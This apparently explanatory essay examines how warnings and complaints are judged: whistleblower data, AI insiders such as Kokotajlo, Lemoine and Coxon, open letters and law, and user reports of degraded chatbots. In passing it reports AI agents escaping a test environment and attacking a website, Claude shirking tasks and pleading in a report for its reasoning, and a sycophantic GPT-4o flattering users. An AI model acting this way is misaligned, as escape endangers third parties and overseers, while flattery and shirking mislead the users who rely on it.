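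These rates measure what companies concluded about themselves, and their investigators may have a reason to find no wrongdoing. The Australian regulator ASIC also found large differences between companies in how many reports they upheld and how long they took to handle them, according to Clayton Utz's *ASIC's expectations for whistleblower programs*.

Many people who report concerns don't give their names. Gregory Keating, of the law firm Littler, discusses NAVEX data in which about 52% of American reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another company that runs reporting lines, says 56% of its cases were anonymous.

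Investigators will probably confirm fewer true reports when they can't question the person who made them, for example about which invoice a report refers to. A low rate of upheld anonymous reports could therefore mislead a manager in the same way as the files on the night cleaners' complaints. Letting investigators send questions to anonymous reporters would help.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

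To inform the design of a whistleblower office for AI, Beri and Baker randomly selected 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, 70–73% were men, and 57–67% suffered retaliation. The ranges reflect missing information. For example, 17 of the 30 definitely suffered retaliation, and the sources were unclear about three more.

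| | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their jobs unjustly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |

At least 87% of the sample had moral motives and at least a third had a grudge, so at least 20% must have had both. An employer who proves that a whistleblower is bitter therefore hasn't shown that bitterness was their only reason for reporting.

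Half of the whistleblowers first reported internally and half externally. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside the organisation. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said. Beri and Baker note that earlier research, which didn't rely on famous cases, also found that whistleblowers move towards outside bodies over time.

The sample contains only people whose reports eventually succeeded, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, so it can't show what makes a report succeed. If nearly all failed whistleblowers also ended up reporting outside their organisations, doing so would be no advantage. The cases are also famous, which probably explains why only 13% sought anonymity when about half of the people who use company reporting lines do. Relying on famous cases may also make retaliation look more common, and internal reporting less effective, than they really are,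 because a report that the boss welcomes rarely makes the news.

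## How warnings from AI company employees have been received

Employees of AI companies have gone public with claims about what contracts say, claims that a computer program has feelings, and forecasts of human extinction. Anybody with a copy of a contract can quickly check what it says. There is no agreed test for whether a program has feelings, and nobody can confirm a forecast of extinction in time to act on it.

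| | Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024 | Blake Lemoine, 2022 | Jacob Coxon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | OpenAI made leavers choose between their shares and their right to criticise it | Google's chatbot system LaMDA was sentient | AI companies are racing to build something that could kill everyone |
| How likely it seemed beforehand | Fairly likely | Very unlikely to most researchers | Experts disagreed widely |
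| The reporter's standing | Two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams | Engineer who tested LaMDA for hateful language | About three years of training models at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evidence | The agreements themselves | Transcripts of conversations | His account of what colleagues believed and how the companies behaved |
| Corroboration | A journalist's investigation and OpenAI's own memo | None from colleagues | Colleagues confirmed the belief, but couldn't confirm the danger |

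### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kokotajlo, who worked mainly on forecasting, announced in April 2024 that he had left OpenAI. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, describes what happened next. On 11 May, Kokotajlo wrote on the online forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. He said the shares he gave up by refusing were worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Journalists valued them at $1.7 million to $2 million.

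Six days later Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, published the terms. Employees who signed could never criticise OpenAI or mention that the agreement existed, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not take back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI then promised to drop the clause from its standard exit agreements and to release most former employees from it.

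Very little of this depended on Kokotajlo's credibility, because he had pointed to documents that other people could read. Altman apologised but said he hadn't known that the agreements let the company take back shares. Outsiders could check that claim too, and Vox reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved the provision.

Before May 2024, a lack of complaints about being silenced from former OpenAI employees was no evidence that the company treated them well, because the agreement that silenced them also forbade them to say they had signed it. More than 500 people may have signed, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites.

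The company's quick response doesn't show that it generally listens to its employees. OpenAI gave up little by promising to leave people's shares alone, since it said it had never cancelled any, while breaking the promise would have lost it a great deal of goodwill. Kokotajlo had also lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it tried to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most things people can. Being right about the contract makes him more credible when he describes how OpenAI treats its staff, but it is little evidence that he can predict what AGI will do.

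### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 The Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. He had sent his managers transcripts containing LaMDA's statements that it was a person and was afraid of being switched off. Google said a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence didn't support them. It suspended him for breaking confidentiality and dismissed him in July.

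Hardly anyone accused Lemoine of inventing the conversations. But like Reid's farmer, who saw an empty stable and inferred a thief, he could have drawn the wrong conclusion from something he really saw. Google had trained LaMDA on a vast amount of human writing and conversation, in which people describe their fears and wishes. LaMDA would probably have learned to produce similar statements whether or not it felt anything. Suppose a sentient LaMDA would answer Lemoine's questions as it did 90% of the time, and a non-sentient one 85% of the time. A reader who initially thought there was a 1% chance that LaMDA was sentient should then raise that estimate to only about 1.06% after reading the transcripts, even if they trust Lemoine completely.

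Several critics pointed out that Lemoine had asked leading questions, including one that assumed LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient. He had also edited several conversations into one. Some of LaMDA's answers were plainly untrue, such as that spending time with friends and family made it happy. The researcher Janelle Shane put similar questions to another language model, GPT-3, but asked what it was like to be a squirrel, and it answered as a squirrel. Her demonstration was especially useful because anyone with access to GPT-3 could repeat it, without needing to form an opinion of Lemoine.

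Google also said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of no one else who had drawn such conclusions. This is weaker evidence against Lemoine's conclusions than it would be against a claim that LaMDA had printed a customer's bank details. If LaMDA had done that, the others would probably have seen something similar, whereas here they had seen much the same kind of text as Lemoine and interpreted it differently. Any colleagues who shared his suspicion also had a reason to keep quiet after they saw what happened to him.

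Other criticisms were about Lemoine himself. Journalists mentioned his religious upbringing, his ordination as a Christian mystic priest and his interest in the occult, and people online called him gullible. Such personal details are ordinarily a poor basis for judging an engineer's report about software, but Lemoine's religion was relevant because he said his belief in LaMDA's sentience rested on his religious convictions. People who didn't share those convictions had less reason to agree with him. His breach of confidentiality gave Google a reason to discipline him but had no bearing on whether LaMDA was sentient.

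Most researchers rejected the claim, and they were right to, given the evidence he offered. Google also said there was a lot of evidence against sentience, which is harder to assess because scientists don't agree on what such evidence would look like. The philosopher David Chalmers, who takes the possibility of conscious AI seriously, later put the chance that the language models of that period were conscious at under 10%.

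### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself.

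Coxon's posts combined a report of what his colleagues believed, a judgement of how the companies behave and a forecast. Other employees could immediately confirm or dispute the first by saying what they believed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct about his colleagues' beliefs. Hubinger personally put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

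Hubinger was answering Coxon, so his reply wasn't independent of the post, but that hardly matters when a person reports his own belief. He also said that his employer had no plan to solve the problem he worked on, which he was better placed to know than Coxon, who trained models. But Hubinger's reply doesn't support everything in Coxon's posts. A company that is trying its best isn't obviously acting irresponsibly, and Hubinger's ten years run until 2036, several years past the end of the decade.

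Coxon's judgement of the companies had less support. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. That prediction may well be true, but people who have never worked at Anthropic can make it too.

Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders disregarding a danger. She quotes Ian Krietzberg, a reporter at Puck News, who said that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company because he revealed nothing private about them. Both are right that he gave investigators nothing to start from. But no document could prove a forecast, so Forlini's complaint is a fairer objection to his claim that the companies are irresponsible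 than to his claim that AI is dangerous.

Her main criticism, that he had failed to say what anyone should do, is partly mistaken. *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, a Croatian news report from Dalmacija Danas, reproduces more of his posts. In them he says that the summer's incidents had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on a pace of development, and that preventing a global race might require costly measures such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He didn't say who should impose the ban or how anyone would enforce it. By November he was more definite, telling AFP that Anthropic should refuse to build AI that automates its own improvement, and that only political action would slow the companies down.

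A warning is no less likely to be true because the person giving it has no remedy. But people who can't think of anything to do about a warning may stop paying attention to it, so Forlini could be right that more specific proposals would have achieved more.

### Attacks on his standing and motives

Critics on the right focused on Coxon himself. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) said that he had been at Anthropic for less than two months, that he spoke with the confidence of an executive, and that his resignation was too well organised to be spontaneous. It also reported that he received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who funds campaigns for AI regulation and has invested in Anthropic. Townhall conceded that none of this necessarily disproved what he said.

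Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months, which fits the May start date given in Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* Such a short time limits what he could have learned about the company, but most of his experience was at OpenAI, which he criticised equally.

The scholarship might matter even if Coxon is honest. If he already expected AI to be catastrophic in 2022, his alarm in 2026 would be weaker evidence that he had seen something frightening at work. According to Mint, he grew worried gradually and was surprised by how quickly models improved at mathematics. To judge how much his inside experience adds, a listener could ask him what he expected when he started and what changed his mind.

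He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Like the waiter's resignation over the balcony, this is evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right. He did keep his OpenAI shares. In November he called them "blood money" at a Stanford University event and said he liked money, which drew ridicule online. A few days later he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

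Those shares could have biased him in either direction. His warning could have made him richer if frightening talk makes AI companies look powerful, or poorer if it leads governments to slow the companies down. People who mocked him for keeping the shares had found an inconsistency between his principles and his conduct. That is a reason to doubt his principles, but the strength of the case that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on what he does with the money.

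### Why this warning spread further

By 10 September Coxon's first post had more than 150 million views. Forlini thinks it may have been the first AI warning to reach the general public, and mentions that a friend who reports on the arts asked her about the coming apocalypse. Seven months earlier Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, had also resigned with a public warning. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* describes his letter as a reflective one that mentioned poets and dangers besides AI, and reports that AI researchers and commentators quickly dissected it. Sharma's job gave him better safety credentials than Coxon, so credentials probably don't explain the difference in reception.

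Timing may explain much of it. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models soon afterwards. These incidents gave people a reason to find a warning plausible before they knew who was giving it. Suppose a reader in June saw a 10% chance that AI companies couldn't control their systems, and an insider's warning would triple her odds. Hearing the warning then would have raised her estimate to 25%. If the incidents had already raised her estimate to 40%, the same warning would have raised it to 67%.

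Forlini also mentions Coxon's confident tone, Hubinger's quick agreement, and worries about jobs and data centres. The experiments with advisers who guessed people's weights found that confidence usually makes a speaker more credible when nobody can yet check the speaker's accuracy. Coxon's message was also much simpler than Sharma's.

He also had help. The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive feature, and Townhall found that three well-known campaigners on AI risk, including Kokotajlo, reposted him within fifteen minutes. A commentator it quotes saw this as the start of a well-funded public relations operation. Coxon told a television interviewer that he hadn't worked with any third parties on coming forward. But he had met Kokotajlo before he left, and Mint reports that Kokotajlo told him he was right to quit. Kokotajlo's support therefore can't be counted as an independent second opinion,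 though talking to a former colleague about resigning is not the same as planning a campaign with him.

### Two open letters

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They warned of risks ranging from misinformation to human extinction and said that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking about these risks. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prohibit criticism, create anonymous reporting channels, support open criticism and not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks. Seven of them gave their names, while the other six, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, stayed anonymous.

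In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*.

The second letter had about 85 times as many signatures, but it isn't 85 times as much evidence that AI is dangerous. Many of the signatories read the same papers, use the same models and eat lunch together, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If the errors in any two people's estimates have a correlation of ρ, and everyone is equally accurate, the average of *n* estimates is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

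n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If signers' judgments have a correlation of only 0.1, thirteen signers provide about as much evidence as six independent people, and 1,100 provide about as much as ten. Adding more signers can never raise the figure above ten. A few people who reached the same view in a different way could therefore add more evidence than another thousand colleagues. Three prominent researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gave the 2024 letter some support of this kind, although they too know the arguments that circulate in the companies.

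The number of signatures matters much more as evidence of what employees think. Each signer of the 2026 letter was reporting their own view, so 1,100 signatures show that at least 1,100 people were willing to put their names to it, even if they all got the idea from the same colleague. The letter therefore supports Coxon's statement that people inside the companies are worried. It can't show what share of employees are worried, because it doesn't distinguish those who disagreed from those who were afraid to sign.

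A single copy of the agreement would have been enough to support the 2024 letter's complaint about contracts, so thirteen signatures were hardly necessary for that claim. The signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, which suggests that they feared the consequences of giving their names, though it doesn't show that the fear was justified.

Several people at AI companies spoke up after Coxon did. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees agreed with him, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Coxon's post had made it easier for them to speak, so their statements were partly a response to it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's top scientist, can't have been following Coxon, because he warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI the day before Coxon's post.

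### Hype, shared culture and honest mistakes

Many sceptics think the warnings are advertising. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who say their products could end humanity are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. He thinks the warnings also distract from the damage AI is already doing. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* similarly calls human extinction a story the AI industry has imposed. Others suspect the companies of seeking rules that only they could meet.

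Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

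This is strong evidence against the idea that executives invented the danger to raise their share prices, but it doesn't rule out that they now find the danger useful. A drug company's founder might have believed in a treatment since she was a student and still exaggerate how well it works to investors.

Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues instead that the warnings are terrible marketing because they encourage politicians to slow the companies down. Senator Bernie Sanders did respond to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development. But Anthropic's public share sale ten weeks after the resignation was the largest ever and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The warning hadn't driven investors away, although nobody knows what the price would have been without it.

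Employees' interests can also differ from their company's. Big Technology says that speaking out can bring a whistleblower podcast appearances, a book deal or a job with a campaign group, but that this doesn't invalidate the warning. How much these incentives matter depends on how many people would give up a well-paid job for the chance of a book deal without believing what they said. Hubinger, who kept his job, had no such opportunity and had a more obvious reason to keep quiet about the missing plan.

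Most of the debate about these warnings is over whether the people raising them are honest or manipulative. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* criticizes this focus for neglecting the possibility that they are sincere and wrong. A sincere belief can spread through a workplace without much evidence, particularly when people who already think AI will transform the world are the most likely to apply for jobs there.

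Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* blames the culture of Silicon Valley, where people like to attach percentages to dramatic possibilities they cannot measure. It also discusses a point by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, that most insiders who predict extinction know little about the fields they expect it to come from. A pretraining researcher may know a lot about how quickly models are improving but much less about pandemics or power grids. Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found his first-hand account of thinking inside the companies plausible and disturbing.

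The survey that Alexander cites only partly addresses this criticism. Academics don't work for the companies, but they are AI researchers too, and they have no record of successful predictions about human extinction. Their answers make it harder to dismiss the concern as peculiar to a few companies, but the 10% figure is still not a measurement. However, the people who call the risk unmeasurable have not shown that it is small.

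### What law and company policies do

A law can protect someone who reports a concern from punishment, or require an investigation. Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that these laws were little use to the signers of the 2024 letter, because the risks they feared weren't illegal.

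California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects certain employees of companies that build the most advanced AI models when they report company activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. The law also helps them be heard by requiring large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, update the reporter monthly on any investigation and tell their directors and officers about reports at least quarterly. But these provisions cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify, and a post on X isn't a protected channel.

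The EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Their motives don't affect whether they qualify, so an employer can't remove the protection by proving that they held a grudge. The directive also requires whoever receives a report, inside a company or at a public authority, to follow it up and normally to tell the reporter within three months what they have done. The European Commission's AI Office runs a channel for anonymous reports. An employee could use it to report that a company had skipped a risk assessment that the AI Act requires, but probably not to argue that the whole industry is moving too fast.

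The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give nationwide protection to current and former employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. It would also make agreements that silence them unenforceable. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill is about retaliation, so a person who reports a problem could keep her job under it and still have her warning ignored.

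Federal programmes give companies more reason to listen, but only to allegations of misconduct. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, says that a company may avoid prosecution by the Department of Justice if it reports its own wrongdoing within 120 days of an internal complaint. The firm therefore advises companies to investigate quickly and to take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, because they may contain a legitimate concern.

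AIWI reports that, as of January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had described its policy and promised to publish it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, gave Anthropic ten out of ten for stating explicitly that its confidentiality agreements can't prevent employees from raising safety concerns. It gave OpenAI and Google seven, and it gave Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies zero. Such a statement protects people who speak, but a published policy helps them to be heard only if it makes clear who will read a report and whether that person is independent of the managers it concerns. AIWI found OpenAI's policy unclear on this, and thought that its promise not to retaliate might not be legally binding.

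Even a binding promise can be hard to enforce. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues say almost no one can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Somebody could test whether the product was safe for children without waiting for a court to decide why she lost her job, which might take years.

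## How user reports of odd AI behaviour are judged

Most people who notice something wrong with an AI system are customers, not employees of the company that made it. They think a chatbot has become stupid, written to them unprompted or come to life. They often can't show anyone else what they saw, because the same question may get a good answer a minute later.

A chatbot's answers vary because the language model behind it calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks one partly at random. Suppose a chatbot answers 5% of questions badly, and a million people each ask it 20 questions a week. Each week, about 2,600 of them will get at least five bad answers by chance. Many of those people may sincerely complain that the chatbot has got worse, although nothing has changed.

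Suppose a fault sends 0.8% of questions to a server that answers half of them badly. The overall share of bad answers rises only from 5% to 5.36%. A company test of 1,000 questions should therefore produce about 54 bad answers instead of 50, and chance alone often moves that number by seven. But a user whose questions all go to the faulty server will get about ten bad answers out of 20, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million times. This user has excellent evidence of a fault, even though an engineer can truthfully reply that the chatbot works fine in testing.

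The company may also have changed something that users can't see, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions it sends to the model with each message. InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who felt it was deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing test results from an older one. Someone who doesn't know about such a change can report only its effects, and screenshots are weak evidence because people can fake them.

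### What a count of complaints can show

Suppose a company gets about 100 complaints a day, with a random variation of about 10, and a new fault adds 10 more. On any one day the fault is invisible, because complaints reach 110 about one day in six anyway. Over 16 days, though, the fault adds 160 complaints, while the random variation in the total grows only with the square root of the number of days, to about 40. The total is then four standard deviations above normal, which luck would produce about once in 30,000 such periods. In general, if a fault adds *d* complaints a day and the daily variation is *s*, the number of standard deviations after *n* days is

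d√n / s

A fault half as large therefore takes four times as long to stand out, or 64 days.

Real feedback is noisier than this. The calculation assumes that each day's variation is independent, but complaints rise for weeks when a company gains customers, and a popular post about a decline prompts its readers to notice mistakes they would have ignored. If the normal daily count drifts up or down by about 10 from month to month, an extra 10 complaints a day is only about one standard deviation above normal, however long the company waits. A company can also see faults that aren't there. If it tracks 50 kinds of complaint, chance alone will put at least one of them two standard deviations above normal on about two days in three.

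The content of complaints can reveal more than their number. If ten customers in one day report Thai words in English answers, and nobody has reported this before, the company can tell that something is wrong without statistics.

### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Users began complaining in early August 2025 that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was giving worse answers, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company found the complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs.

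The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The system also tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first, so some people were badly affected while others noticed nothing.

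The second bug, which began on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into code. The third sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. It depended on details such as which operations ran just before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

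Anthropic says its tests didn't capture what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules protected users but also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so the people who could have diagnosed the fault often couldn't see it. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of a server change, but staff didn't immediately connect the two because the change seemed ordinary.

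The users were right that something was wrong, but the bugs may not have caused every complaint. During the first three weeks, the only known bug affected so few requests that some of the people complaining had probably just been unlucky. They could be right without good evidence, like Fred, who made up a story about Barney that happened to be true.

Anthropic denied that it ever reduces quality because of high demand. Users had to take the company's word for this, but the second bug, which put Thai words in English answers, at least doesn't look like a way of saving money. The company couldn't reproduce the third bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway as a precaution.

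### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Six months later, users of Claude Code began to complain that it ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes on complicated work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three causes, all in the software around the model.

| Change | Dates | What users noticed | Why Anthropic didn't catch it |
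|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March to 7 April | It seemed less intelligent | Tests found only a slight loss, which the company accepted in return for faster answers |
| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | It was forgetful and repeated itself | It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
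| A new instruction told Claude to write less | 16 to 20 April | It wrote worse code | Several weeks of tests showed no decline |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic started looking into the reports in early March but had trouble telling them apart from normal variation, and at first neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. Some employees were using a different version of Claude Code from the one customers had, so their good experience was weak evidence about the public version. Anthropic has since promised that more employees will use the public version.

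A broader set of tests later showed that the instruction to write less had lowered one score by 3%. A drop of that size is easy to miss. On a test of 500 questions that a model gets right 80% of the time, chance alone typically makes two runs differ by about 2.5 percentage points.

Anthropic announced the first change, a lower reasoning setting, in a pop-up window. But one programmer on the forum Hacker News said he learned of it only after the quality of the output "nosedived" and he had lost perhaps a day of work. He could easily have reported a decline and insisted that he had changed nothing.

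Anthropic's early replies made matters worse. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and later said it had made some of the changes for their benefit. Some users said they felt "gaslit", meaning manipulated into doubting their own judgement, and one said he had started to question the quality of his own work. The head of technology at a consultancy pointed out to LeadDev that the detailed explanation came about seven weeks after the first change.

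Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions a reasonable ground for scepticism, the theory that people had got used to a tool that once seemed magical and had begun to notice its flaws. A sceptic on Hacker News added that people had made the same complaint about chatbots since GPT-4 without ever producing evidence, even though they had all their old conversations to compare. Habituation probably explains some complaints, but people can use it to dismiss nearly any of them. Anyone who offers this explanation should say what would count against it, such as Claude doing worse when people repeat a task it used to do well.

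The independent developer Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models weren't to blame. Many users had claimed that Anthropic was secretly weakening Claude because it was short of computing power. They were partly right, since the first change reduced how much Claude reasoned by default. Anthropic says it made the change because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and it denies weakening its models on purpose. Nolan reports that the admission did little to end the speculation, which is understandable after weeks of replies that turned out to be incomplete.

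### Stella Laurenzo's logs

In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, complained on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report bugs. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as writing that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". She supported this with an analysis of months of Claude Code records. According to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Ben Vanik analysed the data. A version of the analysis appears under his username in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) and covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file).

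| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude hadn't recently read | 6% | 24% | 34% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These figures are much better evidence than a feeling that Claude has become lazy, because a user's mood can't change how many files Claude read. But the team had also changed how it worked. It ran one to three sessions at a time in February, and more than five, sometimes more than ten, across ten projects in March. The percentages imply that the first period contained about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the last. Some of the difference could therefore come from a new mix of tasks.

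Another of the analysis's most striking figures is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Vanik's logs, a script caught Claude 173 times after 8 March trying to stop early, avoid responsibility or ask for unnecessary permission, and zero times before. But he built the script in response to this behaviour, so it may have caught nothing earlier only because it didn't exist yet.

The analysis also tested a rumour that Claude reasoned less during American working hours, when demand was high. In the records after 8 March, Claude instead reasoned about 18% less outside those hours. The report still concluded that the amount of reasoning depended on how busy Anthropic's servers were, because the amount varied more from hour to hour than before. Publishing an awkward result is a good sign in a reporter, but this conclusion went well beyond the data, in which one of the most dramatic hourly figures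 was based on 13 samples.

Claude wrote the report from Vanik's data and ended it with a plea to "give me back my ability to think". Several people on Hacker News made fun of this, but Claude's authorship matters only where the argument depends on Claude's opinion. Anyone with the log can check Claude's count of file reads, but Claude has no special knowledge of how Anthropic allocates computing power.

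Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, thanked Laurenzo for the analysis and said that Anthropic had begun to hide Claude's reasoning from users, so reasoning that seemed to be missing might only have been hidden. This doesn't account for the whole decline. According to the analysis, most of the fall in reasoning happened before the end of February, when all of it was still visible in the logs, and the number of files Claude read doesn't depend on whether its reasoning is visible.

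Cherny also said that Claude had set its own thinking time for each step since 9 February. That change fits the mid-February decline better than any of the three causes Anthropic later published, the earliest of which began on 4 March. Anthropic's explanation may therefore be true but not account for everything in Laurenzo's complaint.

Her position clearly helped the complaint spread. Several headlines led with her job at AMD, although PC Gamer says people connected the GitHub account to her only after she posted. TechRadar quotes her statement that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences. That is some corroboration, but people on one team may share projects and habits. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, also mentions a research manager at Microsoft who had set Claude to its maximum effort and still found it sloppy. The post she quotes contained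 no data, and his job may be why a reporter noticed it.

Since Laurenzo had both data and an impressive job, her case can't show which of them persuaded Anthropic. A better test came in the same Hacker News discussion, when a user who didn't state a job said that there was more going on than the change in the default setting. Cherny asked for a bug report so that he could see whether there was a problem or the behaviour was "within variance". Users then posted codes that identified their sessions. Cherny said that he had read five transcripts from one user and confirmed that the sessions were already using high effort, so the default setting wasn't the cause. He reported that Claude had done no reasoning where it invented facts, but had been correct where it reasoned deeply.

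He had changed his explanation within about five hours, according to another commenter, because of evidence from someone whose job he probably didn't know. This is only one case, and he may have read the transcripts so quickly because Laurenzo's post had already attracted attention. His new explanation wasn't certain either. He suggested turning off the feature that let Claude decide how long to think. One person said this made a huge difference, but another tried it and kept getting similarly poor results.

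### A model that felt "slightly off"

In the Anthropic cases, the complaints came from outside the company. OpenAI had a similar problem with complaints from its own testers in April 2025, when it was preparing an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

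OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic model update. Most of the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them identified sycophancy, and the company had no test for it. OpenAI followed the measurements over the testers' impression, which it now says was "the wrong call". It finished releasing the update on 25 April and started withdrawing it three days later.

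The good result from users was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, which it believes probably made the model more agreeable. It then judged the update partly by the same kind of approval. People often like being flattered, so a sycophantic model could do well in such a trial because it flattered them.

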